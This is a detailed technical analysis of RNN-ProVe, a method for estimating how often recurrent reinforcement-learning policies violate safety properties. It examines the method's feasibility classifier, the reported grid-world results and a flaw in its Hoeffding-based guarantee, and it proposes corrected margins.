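With ε and δ both set to 0.0005, as in the experiments, the first test needs about 16,600 sequences. A counterexample is certain, but a "satisfied" verdict is only statistical and depends on the distribution of test sequences. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026) uses the same sample-size formula for automata that read tree-structured inputs.

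On 138 specifications, the property-directed method found violations in 109 and took 21 seconds on average. Learning a full automaton and then checking it found violations in 30 and took 444 seconds. Plain random sampling found violations in 122, the most of the three, and took 92 seconds, but its counterexamples averaged 111 symbols, compared with 11 for the property-directed method. Shorter counterexamples make it easier to find the underlying fault.

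A third possibility is to limit the error while building the machine. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) does this for models that generate a sequence one item at a time. It follows possible continuations, drops unlikely ones, and proves a bound on the resulting error. An analyst could do the same for a recurrent policy by keeping the exact hidden state for each likely history and counting every dropped history as a possible violation. In the world without consecutive 1s, dropping three-input histories with probability below 5% removes only the history 1, 0, 1. None of the remaining histories violates the property, so the probability of a violation is at most 1%.

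If an engineer deploys the controller instead of the network, as Hudák and colleagues intend, the two no longer have to agree. The network is then only a way to find a good controller. This doesn't help an auditor who has to assess a network already in use.

### Dependence on the environment model

Even for a deployed controller, the guarantee holds only if the environment model is right. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023) write in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* that "provable guarantees relate to the model and not the actual system". The model must include the probability of every transition. RNN-ProVe does not need these probabilities because it works from sampled runs. In the three-node example, if a 1 followed each 0 with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1, the first machine's long-run violation rate at observation 0 would be 20% instead of 10%.

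Hudák and colleagues reduce this dependence by checking a controller against a whole set of models and reporting the worst result. On a drone task with 3,200 variants, their controllers reached the goal with probability 0.59 in the worst variant, compared with 0.01 for an earlier method. Extraction lost more performance in these harder settings. On one obstacle-avoidance task with 7,056 variants, the performance gap between the network and the controller widened as the network improved. An imitation network with the same design but a continuous memory matched the original network, so Hudák and colleagues attribute the gap to the controller's limited number of nodes.

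## How does RNN-ProVe estimate the share of violating histories?

RNN-ProVe tests the original network, so the analyst doesn't have to show that a finite machine behaves the same way. Marzari and Marchesini train a classifier to recognise feasible hidden states, then measure how many of the states it accepts lead to the prohibited action.

### The procedure

While reinforcement learning trains the policy, the software records pairs (s, h), where s is the true state of the environment, such as the agent's cell in the grid, and h is the policy's hidden state at that moment. Marzari and Marchesini use these pairs to train a feasibility classifier C. Given s and h, C returns 1 if it predicts that h can occur in s, and 0 if not. In the experiments, C is a small feedforward network with two hidden layers of 64 units each.

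The analyst then picks a state s to check, takes the observation o that the agent receives there, and does the following:

1. Draw n hidden states uniformly at random from the box H.
2. Keep each h for which C(s, h) = 1.
3. Run the policy for one step on each of these, with o as the observation, and compute the margin f(h, o).
4. Report the share of the kept hidden states whose margin is zero or less.

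In symbols, if N hidden states remain after filtering, the estimate is

p̂ = (number of kept h with f(h, o) ≤ 0) / N

In the 4×4 run, about 1,800 of the 127,359 kept hidden states led to a collision, so p̂ was 1.42%. RNN-ProVe must record the hidden states just before the policy processes o, because otherwise step 3 would give the policy the same observation twice.

Because the draws are uniform, p̂ estimates the violating share of the volume that C accepts, which can differ from the violating share of histories. In the world without consecutive 1s, only one of the five feasible values of the one-number memory, 0.625, violates the property. If C accepts anything up to 0.02 above each of the four safe values and up to 0.04 above 0.625, the accepted length is 0.12, of which 0.04 violates the property. RNN-ProVe would report about 33%, although one history in five violates the property.

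### What the classifier learns from

C takes the true state of the environment, s, as an input. The agent never sees s, but a simulator can supply it. Marzari and Marchesini point out that methods for training several agents together often use the true state anyway, and that the deployed policy doesn't need it. But an auditor who receives only the finished network has no training records and would need a simulator to collect new pairs.

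The records must also cover the feasible hidden states well. Marzari and Marchesini rely on maximum-entropy exploration, which encourages the agent to vary its actions, and they say it gave enough coverage in their experiments. With poor coverage, the method can miss a violation completely. In the one-number example, the violating history 1, 0, 1 has a probability of 1%, so a dataset of 100 histories has a 37% chance of missing it. The classifier would then probably reject 0.625, and the estimated violation rate would be zero. Testing the classifier on part of the same dataset wouldn't expose the error, because that part would lack the history too.

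Recording during training causes another problem, because the network's weights are still changing. Suppose the one-number memory had the update h′ = h/2 + 0.7x early in training and h′ = h/2 + x/2 at the end. The history 0, 0, 1 produced the violating value 0.7 under the old weights, but it produces the safe value 0.5 under the final weights. No history of three inputs now leads to 0.7. If the dataset still contains that value, the classifier learns to accept a violation that can't happen. An engineer can avoid this by storing the observations and actions and running them through the finished network to get the current hidden states. Marzari and Marchesini don't mention doing so.

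The training algorithm can also create impossible hidden states. Marzari and Marchesini trained the navigation policies with DRQN, which Hausknecht and Stone introduced in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (2015). DRQN uses a recurrent network to estimate the future reward of each action. It can train on whole episodes, carrying the hidden state forward from the start, or on segments that start at random points in an episode, with the hidden state reset to zero at the start of each segment. A hidden state computed after such a reset reflects a history that begins mid-episode, so it may never occur when the agent acts. Marzari and Marchesini appear to have trained on whole episodes, which avoids this problem.

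A more serious gap is that they don't explain where the classifier's infeasible examples come from. All the pairs they describe recording are feasible, and a classifier trained only on those could get a perfect score by accepting everything. An obvious solution is to draw hidden states at random from H and label them infeasible, since a random draw almost never matches a feasible hidden state exactly. But this is hard to reconcile with the published numbers. The 4×4 classifier accepted 12.7% of random draws, so if such draws made up half of its test set, it would have been wrong about 6% of the time. Its reported error is 0.03%. (This assumes that the classifier accepts a similar share in other cells.)

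Another option is to pair a hidden state recorded in one cell with a different cell and label the pair infeasible. The classifier would then learn to match hidden states to cells, but it would get no examples from the parts of H that no history reaches, where most random draws land. The test set could also consist almost entirely of feasible pairs, and an accuracy of 99.97% would then be little evidence of how often the classifier accepts infeasible hidden states.

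No public code seems to settle the question. In November 2025, before the RNN-ProVe paper appeared, Marzari's repository of verification tools, *ProbVerNet*, contained ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe but nothing for recurrent networks. According to his *news 2026* page, the AI conference IJCAI accepted the paper in May 2026, but no later version with the missing detail seems to be available.

### The tasks

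The navigation task is the grid world described earlier, in sizes 4×4, 8×8 and 16×16, with policies that use GRU memories of 4, 8 and 12 entries respectively. A violation is an action that leads to a collision. Marzari and Marchesini describe it in one passage as an action that "eventually leads to a collision", but the procedure evaluates only one action, so it can't detect later collisions.

The other task comes from *Macro-Action-Based Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Hoffman and Amato, 2020). Two robots must push a large box to a goal area, and the box moves only if both push at the same time. Each robot sees only the cell in front of it. In Xiao and colleagues' version, the robots earn 100 points for delivering the large box and lose 5 if one of them pushes it alone. A robot facing the box can't see whether its partner is beside it, so it has to judge from memory whether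 to push or wait.

Marzari and Marchesini check whether both robots choose to push when they are in position in front of the box, and they report the rate for the worse robot. A violation here is a missed push, which is a failure of cooperation rather than a safety hazard. The grids are 10×10 and 20×20, with memories of 16 and 32 entries, and each robot has its own classifier.

For each task, the researchers trained ten policies independently and verified each one after its performance levelled off. They also trained three classifiers from different random starting weights, and the estimates barely changed. This suggests the estimates don't depend much on the starting weights, but all three classifiers could still share errors because they learned from the same kind of data.

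### Reported violation rates

Marzari and Marchesini compare RNN-ProVe with two alternatives. Unfiltered sampling skips the classifier and runs the policy on every hidden state drawn from H. The baseline mentioned earlier adapts the sloping bounds that Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019) designed in *POPQORN* for classifiers whose inputs change slightly. *POPQORN* also bounds the products in LSTM and GRU updates.

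That method cannot determine which hidden states are feasible, so Marzari and Marchesini added a procedure that can, called an oracle. On the 4×4 grid, they ran the baseline with an exact oracle and with RNN-ProVe's classifier. On the larger grids, they used only the classifier. The table shows average violation rates, using the larger samples for RNN-ProVe.

| Task | Memory entries | Unfiltered sampling | Baseline, exact oracle | Baseline, classifier | RNN-ProVe |
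|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 4×4 | 4 | 23.87% | 1.44% | 1.43% | 1.42% |
| Navigation 8×8 | 8 | 21.24% | not run | 13.01% | 13.37% |
| Navigation 16×16 | 12 | 4.94% | not run | timeout | 0.79% |
| Box pushing 10×10 | 16 | not run | not run | not run | 1.18% |
| Box pushing 20×20 | 32 | not run | not run | not run | 1.73% |

The averages can hide large differences between policies. An average of 1.42% could mean that all ten policies fail occasionally, or that one fails for 14.2% of the accepted hidden states and the other nine never do. An engineer choosing which policy to deploy would need each policy's result.

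They can also hide differences between cells. For the 8×8 grid, Marzari and Marchesini published a map that colours each cell by its violation rate, and the failures are concentrated in certain cells near obstacles. This map is probably the most useful output for an engineer, who could collect more training data in those cells. The policies had earned high rewards in training, so the average reward did not reveal these failures.

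### What the comparisons test

Filtering lowered the estimated violation rate on both grids, but much more on the 4×4 grid. There, unfiltered sampling gave a rate about 17 times as high as RNN-ProVe's. If the averages are treated as a single run, about 239,000 of a million random hidden states led to a collision. The classifier accepted fewer than 1% of these and about 16% of the safe ones. On the 8×8 grid, the acceptance rates were closer, at about 7% for violating hidden states and 12% for safe ones.

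Only the 4×4 grid provides evidence on whether the classifier filters correctly. There, replacing the exact oracle with the classifier changed the baseline's result from 1.44% to 1.43%. Marzari and Marchesini conclude that the training histories covered a large part of the feasible ones. The close match is good evidence for a memory with four entries, but they don't describe the exact oracle. A complete list of the feasible hidden states would have zero volume, so the oracle must either accept nearby states too or count states instead of measuring volume. The two oracles could also accept different sets of hidden states and still produce similar averages, so comparing their answers on individual hidden states would be a stronger test.

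On the 8×8 grid, the baseline and RNN-ProVe use the same classifier to identify feasible hidden states. Their estimates, 13.01% and 13.37%, show that random sampling gives a similar answer to the much slower baseline when both rely on that classifier. If the classifier wrongly accepted a large group of violating hidden states, both estimates would be too high.

The 16×16 result has no such check because the baseline didn't finish. The classifier's error on its test set was 1.64%, about twice the reported violation rate of 0.79%. The classifier's mistakes could therefore account for all the violations it let through, or it could have wrongly rejected a similar number of real ones. The published error margin of 2.61 percentage points is also larger than the estimate.

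Marzari and Marchesini write that RNN-ProVe's components are necessary and "sufficient to produce accurate probabilistic estimates of behavioral violations". The experiments support the need for some kind of filter, but they support the accuracy of RNN-ProVe's filter only on the smallest grid. In their survey, Marzari and colleagues leave RNN-ProVe out of the table of methods and still treat describing feasible histories as an open problem.

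### How much the classifier accepts

Marzari and Marchesini ran RNN-ProVe with two sample sizes, and the number of accepted hidden states should grow in proportion to the number drawn. In navigation it did, but in box pushing ten times as many draws gave only about twice as many accepted hidden states:

| Task | Accepted from 100,000 draws | Accepted from 1,000,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation 4×4 | 12,637 | 127,359 |
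| Navigation 8×8 | 10,890 | 110,293 |
| Navigation 16×16 | 12,775 | 127,015 |
| Box pushing 10×10 | 20,320 | 41,061 |
| Box pushing 20×20 | 32,413 | 65,027 |

Chance can't explain why the acceptance rate on the 10×10 grid fell from 20.3% to 4.1%, because with 100,000 draws and a rate of 20%, random variation is normally only a few tenths of a percentage point. Marzari and Marchesini don't comment on the difference. The simplest explanation is that the larger box-pushing runs used 200,000 draws instead of a million, since the accepted counts fit that number closely. The running times also fit this explanation, as they grew by factors of 2.5 and 3.4 in box pushing but 5 to 9 in navigation. If so, the violation rates would still be valid, because they depend only on the accepted hidden states.

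The acceptance rates are also surprisingly high for the larger memories. If C accepts only hidden states that are close to a recorded one in every entry, each recorded state has a small box of accepted states around it. With four entries, 10,000 such boxes could fill 12.7% of H while extending only 3% of the range in each direction. With 32 entries, a small box fills almost none of H, because its share of the volume shrinks with every added entry. Even if the dataset held ten million hidden states, the boxes would have to extend more than a quarter of the range in each direction to fill 6.5% of H, the lower of the two acceptance rates on the 20×20 grid.

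Some of the hidden states that C accepts there must therefore differ from every recorded one in at least one entry by more than a quarter of the range. Some of these may be feasible, since no dataset contains every history. But the 1.73% figure depends on how the classifier generalises far from its data, and Marzari and Marchesini didn't test that generalisation for a memory of that size.

### Seconds and milliseconds

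With a million draws, RNN-ProVe took 0.027 seconds on the 4×4 grid, while the baseline with the exact oracle took 223 seconds. On the 8×8 grid, RNN-ProVe took 0.021 seconds and the baseline took 17.5 minutes, about 50,000 times as long. On the 16×16 grid, RNN-ProVe took 0.022 seconds and the baseline reached its 45-minute limit.

Marzari and Marchesini don't say what these times include. The times can hardly include training the classifier, which took 1,000 passes through the dataset, and must also exclude collecting the data, which happens while the policy trains. The same classifier works for every cell, so the time spent preparing it matters less if the analyst checks many situations. But a different policy needs a new classifier, as does the same policy after further training. It's also unclear what hardware produced these times, because the paper lists only CPU machines for the experiments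 but elsewhere attributes the short times to parallel execution on a GPU.

Most of RNN-ProVe's speed comes from sampling. Unfiltered sampling of a million hidden states took 0.024 seconds, about the same as RNN-ProVe. The baseline is slow because it computes bounds over whole regions, which an estimate doesn't require. The experiments don't compare RNN-ProVe with other sampling methods that produce feasible hidden states, which would be a fairer test.

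### Running the policy instead

The most obvious method of that kind is to run the policy in its environment and record what it does each time it reaches s. Every hidden state the policy has at s is feasible by definition, so this method needs no classifier. Each run also provides the history that caused any violation, which an engineer can replay. RNN-ProVe returns only a hidden state, so finding a history that leads to it would require a separate search.

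On the 4×4 grid, an analyst could check every history up to a reasonable length. The shortest route to the goal takes six moves, and there are about 1.4 million sequences of one to ten moves. If moves always succeed, each sequence determines one history, and extending a sequence by one move takes one step of the network. Checking them all would then take about 1.4 million steps, which is similar to RNN-ProVe's million draws. Marzari and Marchesini say that listing the histories may be better for very small problems.

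Listing the histories is impossible on the 16×16 grid, where the shortest route takes 30 moves and there are about 10^18 sequences of that length. But the analyst could sample them by running the policy with occasional random actions. Estimating the true rate to within one percentage point with 99% confidence requires about 26,500 independent visits to s, by a standard sampling bound. If one run in a hundred reaches s and a run lasts about 30 steps, the network must run for around 80 million steps. At the speed Marzari and Marchesini report for unfiltered sampling, this would take about two seconds, plus the time to simulate the grid.

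The result would measure something slightly different, because common histories would count more than rare ones. It would also depend on how often the agent acts randomly. With a fixed start and no randomness, there is only one run to observe. This could happen in box pushing, which *Asynchronous Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes as deterministic, with episodes of at most 100 steps.

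Marzari and Marchesini interpret the rate more broadly, as the likelihood of bad behaviour when the agent reaches s "from arbitrary feasible histories", such as those that noise might cause. A policy can have a high violation rate in this sense and still never fail in normal use, because its usual route avoids the histories that lead to violations. Knowing about those histories is still useful if the robot might slip or somebody might move it.

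Even for this question, the experiments omit a simpler comparison. The dataset already contains hidden states that real histories produced in s. An analyst could recompute them with the final weights, remove duplicates and run the policy on each one, without a classifier or random draws. The classifier adds a prediction about histories that training never recorded. If both methods gave the same rate, the classifier would be unnecessary for estimating it. Otherwise, the analyst would have to check whether the extra hidden states can occur by looking for histories that produce them.

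## What does the RNN-ProVe guarantee cover, and does its proof hold?

Marzari and Marchesini publish each violation rate with an error tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. On the 4×4 grid, for example, the rate is 1.42%, with ε = 1.0% and δ = 1%. If the guarantee holds, the true rate is between 0.42% and 2.42% with at least 99% confidence. The tolerance must cover chance variation in the sample and mistakes by the feasibility classifier C. The calculation for the sample is sound, but the step that deals with the classifier is flawed, and correcting it makes the margins for navigation four to seven times as wide.

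### Hoeffding's inequality

Both parts of the guarantee use a theorem that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. It limits how far an average of random measurements is likely to be from its true value. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives it for the sum S of n independent random numbers, where the i-th number always lies between a_i and b_i:

P(|S − E[S]| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2t² / Σ(b_i − a_i)²)

E[S] is the expected value of the sum. To estimate a violation rate, an analyst records 1 for each hidden state that violates the property and 0 for each one that doesn't. Every b_i − a_i is then 1, so the sum in the denominator is n. An error of ε in the average is an error of t = nε in the sum, which gives

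P(|estimate − true rate| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives the required sample size:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε and δ both at 1%, n is about 26,500, the figure given earlier for visits to a state. Halving ε quadruples the sample, but making δ ten times smaller adds only about 11,500 draws. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the hidden state, so a memory with 32 entries needs no larger sample than one with 4.

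### How the theorem divides the error

RNN-ProVe applies the inequality to two estimates. The first is ê, the error rate that Marzari and Marchesini measure for the classifier C on M labelled examples kept out of its training. The second is p̂, the share of property violations among the N hidden states that C accepts during verification. It estimates p_C, the same share among all the hidden states C would accept.

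Each use has its own tolerance and failure probability, and the theorem adds them up:

ε = ê + ε_clf + ε_ver

δ = δ_clf + δ_ver

The failure probabilities add because the chance that at least one of two things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances. The sample sizes must satisfy

M ≥ ln(2/δ_clf) / (2ε_clf²)

N ≥ ln(2/δ_ver) / (2ε_ver²)

In the paper's worked example, the classifier has a measured error of 1%, and the target is a total tolerance of 5% with 99.9% confidence. That leaves 2% for each of the other two tolerances and 0.0005 for each failure probability. The formula gives ln(4,000)/0.0008, or 10,368 samples for each part. Marzari and Marchesini print ln(2,000) and an answer of 10,362. The logarithm is probably a misprint, since ln(2,000) would give 9,502, and their answer is only six samples too low.

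The total of about 20,700 queries leaves out the hidden states that C rejects. At the 4×4 grid's acceptance rate of 12.7%, the analyst has to draw about 81,000 hidden states to keep 10,368, which still takes only milliseconds.

N is random because it depends on how many draws C accepts. But for any given N, the accepted hidden states are independent draws from the region that C accepts, so the inequality still applies. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) uses the same argument for image classifiers that can decline to answer.

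### Rebuilding the published margins

Marzari and Marchesini don't give M for their experiments, but their margins fit the assumption that M equals N and that δ is split evenly. For the smaller 4×4 run, with 12,637 accepted hidden states and ê = 0.03%, the calculation is

ε_clf = ε_ver = √(ln(400) / (2 × 12,637)) = 1.54%

ε = 0.03% + 1.54% + 1.54% = 3.11%

This is the published figure, and the same method reproduces all the others to within 0.03 percentage points.

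The assumption that M equals N is odd, though. It means drawing ten times as many hidden states for verification also reduces the uncertainty about the classifier, although those states have no labels and can't be used to measure its accuracy. Unless the researchers enlarged the validation set to match each run, ε_clf should have stayed the same. With a fixed validation set of 10,000 examples, ε_clf would be 1.73%, and the 4×4 margin could never fall below 1.76%, however many hidden states they drew.

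Even taken at face value, some of the certificates establish less than the paper claims. Marzari and Marchesini describe the 16×16 policies as having violation rates below 1% under the stated guarantees. The estimate is 0.79%, but the margin is 2.61 percentage points, so the certificate only establishes a rate of at most 3.4%. For box pushing, the upper limits are 2.9% on the smaller grid and 3.9% on the larger one. All three intervals include zero, so they don't establish that the policies ever violate the property.

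### The step that fails

The objections below come from an independent check of the proof, not from a published review.

The proof splits the total error into two gaps. One is between p̂ and p_C, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds it by ε_ver. The other is between p_C and the true rate p*. For this gap, Marzari and Marchesini apply the inequality to the validation set and conclude that

|p_C − p*| ≤ ε_clf

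But the validation set measures how often the classifier is wrong. If e is its true error rate, the inequality gives

|ê − e| ≤ ε_clf

This is a statement about two error rates. It puts no limit on the difference between two violation rates.

A classifier that accepts everything shows the problem. With a large enough validation set, ε_clf is close to zero, so the first inequality would make p_C almost equal to the true rate. But accepting everything is the same as unfiltered sampling, which gave 23.87% on the 4×4 grid, while the baseline with the exact oracle gave 1.44%.

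The final theorem is weaker because it adds ê to the tolerance. The corrected claim would be that the two violation rates differ by at most ê + ε_clf, which is roughly the classifier's error rate. Whether this is true depends on the denominator of each rate.

### A share of which hidden states?

Suppose an analyst draws n hidden states and k of them are both accepted and violating. If the classifier misclassifies 1% of the draws, k is off by at most 1% of n. The corrected claim therefore holds for k/n, the share of all draws. This share also matches the paper's target, the violating set's share of the whole box H.

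But RNN-ProVe reports k/N, the share of accepted draws that violate the property. On the 8×8 grid, about 14,700 of a million draws were accepted and violated the property, which is 13.37% of the accepted hidden states but only 1.47% of H. According to the theorem, these two shares should be within 1.05 percentage points of each other, but they differ by almost 12. A perfect classifier would not fix this, because the mismatch comes from dividing by the number of accepted draws instead of all draws. On the 4×4 grid, the two shares are 1.42% and 0.18%, a factor of about eight apart.

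The one-number memory gives a case with no classifier error at all. In the world without consecutive 1s, extending each of the five feasible values upwards by 0.05 gave a violating share of 20% of the thickened set and 5% of H. With a perfect classifier and very large samples, RNN-ProVe would report 20%, and the theorem would guarantee that the share of H is almost exactly that. (Without the thickening, the violating set has no volume, so the theorem's target is zero for every policy.)

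Reporting k/n is the simplest way to make the theorem true. For the 8×8 grid, this would give 1.47% with a margin of about 0.7 points, if ê applies to the draws and M is as large as the margins imply. But this number is of little use to an engineer because it depends on the size of the box the analyst chose. Doubling the range of all eight entries would divide it by 256. Marzari and Marchesini interpret their results as shares of feasible histories, which requires a different bound.

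### How far the rate among accepted states can be wrong

Suppose a hidden state is drawn uniformly from H. Let C also stand for the event that the classifier accepts it, F for the event that it is feasible in the thickened sense, and V for the event that it violates the property. Let a be the probability of C, and e the probability that the classifier is wrong. An engineer wants the rate r = P(V | F), but RNN-ProVe estimates P(V | C).

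By the definition of r, P(V and F) − r·P(F) is zero, so subtracting it changes nothing:

a·(P(V | C) − r) = [P(V and C) − r·P(C)] − [P(V and F) − r·P(F)]

Hidden states that the classifier judges correctly contribute the same amount to both brackets and cancel. Each remaining hidden state contributes its own probability multiplied by 1 − r or −r, neither of which is larger than 1 in size, so the whole difference is at most e. Dividing by a gives

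|P(V | C) − r| ≤ e/a

The division by a is needed because the classifier's mistakes are counted over all draws, while the violation rate covers only the accepted ones. If C accepts one draw in eight, mistakes on 1% of the draws can shift the rate by 8 percentage points. Geifman and El-Yaniv's formula for classifiers that can abstain likewise takes the errors on answered questions as a share of all questions, then divides by the share answered.

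A general lemma in *DNF Learning via Locally Mixing Random Walks* (2025) limits how much conditioning on an event can magnify the difference between two probability distributions. For this problem, it gives a bound of 2e/a, twice the e/a from the direct argument. No smaller multiple of e/a would work in every case, because r is zero and P(V | C) is exactly e/a when no feasible hidden state violates the property and all the classifier's mistakes are violating states that it wrongly accepts.

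For the 16×16 grid, e/a is 1.64% divided by 12.7%, or about 13%. If every mistake is a feasible, violating hidden state that C wrongly rejects, then violations make up 0.10% + 1.64% = 1.74% of the draws and feasible states make up 12.70% + 1.64% = 14.34%. The true violation rate is then 1.74/14.34, or 12.1%. If the mistakes instead include all the accepted violations, the true rate is zero. A classifier error of 1.64% is therefore compatible with any violation rate from 0% to 12%, even before allowing for sampling error.

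A corrected margin uses (ê + ε_clf)/a in place of ê + ε_clf. The table shows the corrected margin for the larger navigation runs, still assuming that M equals N.

| Grid | Estimate | Published margin | Corrected margin | Highest rate allowed, published | Highest rate allowed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 1.42% | 1.00 | 4.5 | 2.4% | 5.9% |
| 8×8 | 13.37% | 1.05 | 5.3 | 14.4% | 18.7% |
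| 16×16 | 0.79% | 2.61 | 17.2 | 3.4% | 18.0% |

The margins are in percentage points and are calculated as if a were known exactly, which is nearly true after a million draws. The accepted counts suggest that the larger box-pushing runs used 200,000 draws, which would make the corrected margins about 5 points. If those runs used a million draws, the corrected margins would be about 23 points.

The corrected margins are for the worst case, in which all the classifier's mistakes push the rate in the same direction. On the 4×4 grid, the exact oracle and the classifier agree closely, so the worst case is unlikely there. There is no such evidence for the larger grids.

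### What the validation data must look like

The corrected margins are valid only if ê measures the classifier's error on the hidden states that RNN-ProVe draws during verification. RNN-ProVe draws these uniformly from H, all for the single environment state s that the analyst is checking. Marzari and Marchesini instead tested the classifier on 20% of their dataset. The feasible examples in that dataset came from the policy's runs, but the origin of the infeasible ones is unknown.

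The difference can be large. Suppose C accepts every feasible hidden state and 2% of the infeasible ones. Its error is 1% on a test set with equal numbers of each. But if only 1% of uniform draws are feasible, C accepts that 1% plus infeasible draws making up another 1.98% of the total, so about two-thirds of the hidden states it accepts can't occur. If the infeasible ones all violate the property and the feasible ones never do, RNN-ProVe reports a violation rate of 66% for a safe policy.

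Online platforms face the same problem when they use a language model to estimate how much of their content breaks the rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) finds that false positives dominate the error when violations are rare, because the relative error scales with the false positive rate divided by the true prevalence. It therefore recommends sampling the validation examples the same way as the content used for the estimate, since error rates measured on whatever examples are at hand can be misleading.

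An average over all environment states can also hide failures in a single state. The 16×16 grid has about 205 cells without obstacles. If the test examples are spread evenly over these cells, the classifier could have an average error of 1.64% and still be wrong about every example in three of them. An engineer checking one of those cells would get a meaningless estimate with a margin that makes it look reliable.

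Hoeffding's inequality also assumes independent examples, but consecutive hidden states in an episode are closely related. Suppose, as an extreme case, that each episode supplies 30 hidden states and the classifier gets either all of them right or all of them wrong. The 10,368 validation examples in the paper's calculation would then be equivalent to only about 346 independent examples, and ε_clf would be 11% instead of 2%. Splitting the dataset at random makes this problem harder to notice, because states from the same episode end up in both the training and test sets. Marzari and Marchesini don't say whether they kept each episode's states together when they split the data.

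The inequality has versions for dependent data. *Hoeffding's lemma for Markov Chains and its applications to statistical learning* (2018) proves one for sequences in which each item depends on the one before. Its bound includes the spectral gap, a measure of how quickly the influence of earlier items fades, and becomes the ordinary bound when the items are independent. A simpler solution is to take only one validation example from each episode.

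Choosing the classifier's settings can also make ê too low. The grid search covered 54 combinations of learning rate, training length, number of layers and layer size. If the researchers picked the best combination on the same examples they used to measure ê, the inequality has to hold for all 54 classifiers at once, which would make ε_clf about 30% larger. A separate validation set, used only once, would avoid the problem.

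### Correcting the estimate instead of widening the margin

If an analyst knows how often the classifier makes each kind of mistake, it's possible to correct the estimate itself. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, do this for language models that grade other models' answers. They use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true share = (accepted share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

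For RNN-ProVe, sensitivity would be the share of feasible hidden states that C accepts, and specificity the share of infeasible ones that it rejects. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. If 10% of the answers are correct, this judge approves 36% of them, and the formula recovers the true 10% from that 36%.

The analyst can compute the margin f(h, o) for every draw, so only feasibility is uncertain. It makes sense, then, to apply the formula separately to violating and safe draws. On the 16×16 grid, about 49,400 of a million unfiltered draws violated the property, and the classifier accepted about 1,000 of these, or 2.0%. If the classifier's specificity is 98.36%, in line with its reported accuracy, and its sensitivity is 100%, the formula leaves about 200 feasible violating states and 112,000 feasible safe ones. This lowers the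 violation rate from 0.79% to 0.17%. If the specificity among violating draws is slightly below 98%, the formula leaves no feasible violating states.

The real specificity could be higher or lower than this, because the published accuracy counts false positives and false negatives together. This makes the corrected rate uncertain too, and Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in their confidence intervals.

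They also show that their estimate remains unbiased under a shift between the calibration data and the test data, where some other corrections become biased. For RNN-ProVe, the share of feasible hidden states could therefore differ between validation and verification, but the formula still requires sensitivity and specificity to be the same in both. Specificity measured on hidden states from the wrong grid cell may not apply to random points in H, which could be much easier or harder to reject.

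Collecting more calibration data doesn't solve this. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) describes a correction that used 288 audited items to adjust an automatic scorer's results on 300 others. After the correction, the interval for the difference between two experimental conditions ran from −14.6 to 19.7 percentage points. A larger audit would have narrowed the interval, but the result would still have depended on the assumption that the scorer's error rates were the same for both sets of items.

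### Histories that training never produced

The theorem does not account for feasible histories missing from the dataset. C may reject every hidden state that these histories produce, even when ê is zero.

Suppose training recorded only one of the two routes to the cell beside the obstacle, and the agent turns away after taking that route. With large enough samples, RNN-ProVe could then certify a violation rate arbitrarily close to zero, even though the true rate is 50% if the two hidden states count equally.

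Drawing more samples from H doesn't help, because C rejects the missing states every time. The failure probability δ accounts for the randomness of sampling with the same kinds of data, but not for the chance that the training runs missed some states.

The dataset can also contain hidden states that the network produced with earlier weights and that can no longer occur. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (Clark, Evers and Hare, 2025) calls this problem state-staleness. If stale hidden states are in both the training and test parts of the dataset, the classifier can accept them and still get a perfect test score. Burn-in partly fixes this by having the network reprocess some of the preceding observations to rebuild its memory. But Clark and colleagues note that a short burn-in produces atypical hidden states, so replaying whole histories with the final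 weights is safer.

### Stated limits and a possible repair

Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that RNN-ProVe handles only discrete states, actions and observations. For continuous ones, they suggest dividing the space into finitely many cells or over-approximating the reachable hidden states. They also note that very low violation rates need large samples, because the sample size grows with 1/ε².

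The RNN-ProVe paper also acknowledges that its certificates depend on the classifier's accuracy and on how well training covered the feasible histories. It describes both dependencies as "characterized through bounded-error, high-confidence guarantees", but the tolerance ε has only two terms for the classifier and one for sampling, with none for coverage.

A repaired guarantee would start by changing the target from a share of H to the violating share of the feasible hidden states in s. Feasibility needs a definition that gives the set a volume, such as lying within a fixed distance of a hidden state that some history produces under the final weights. The analyst would then draw validation states uniformly from H, label each one, and measure the classifier's error for that particular s. The guarantee would be

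|p̂ − r| ≤ ε_ver + (ê + ε_clf)/a

with probability at least 1 − δ_clf − δ_ver. If a is itself an estimate, the analyst should replace it with a lower confidence limit and add that limit's failure probability to the total.

Dividing by a means that validation needs many more labelled hidden states. Limiting the classifier's part of the sampling error to 2 percentage points on the 4×4 grid requires an ε_clf of 0.25%. At the confidence level in the paper's example, this takes about 640,000 labelled hidden states instead of 10,368.

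Measuring the two kinds of mistakes separately takes fewer labelled states. Let w be the share of accepted hidden states that are infeasible, and u the share of feasible hidden states that C rejects. The violation rates among accepted and feasible states can each differ from the rate in the overlap of the two sets, but a short calculation shows that they differ from each other by at most the larger of w and u. Since w is a share of the accepted states, labelling 10,368 of them is enough to estimate it to within 2 percentage points.

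Marzari and colleagues define error as a share of the returned region in their work on RF-ProVe, so a suitable definition existed before RNN-ProVe.

Hidden states are harder to label than the points in RF-ProVe, where running the network once shows whether a point belongs to the preimage. An analyst needs a history that leads close to a hidden state to label it feasible, and a proof that no such history exists to label it infeasible. An exact oracle can supply both on the 4×4 grid, so Marzari and Marchesini could have measured w and u there. On the 16×16 grid, a search might confirm that some accepted hidden states are feasible, but a failed search wouldn't show that the others are infeasible.

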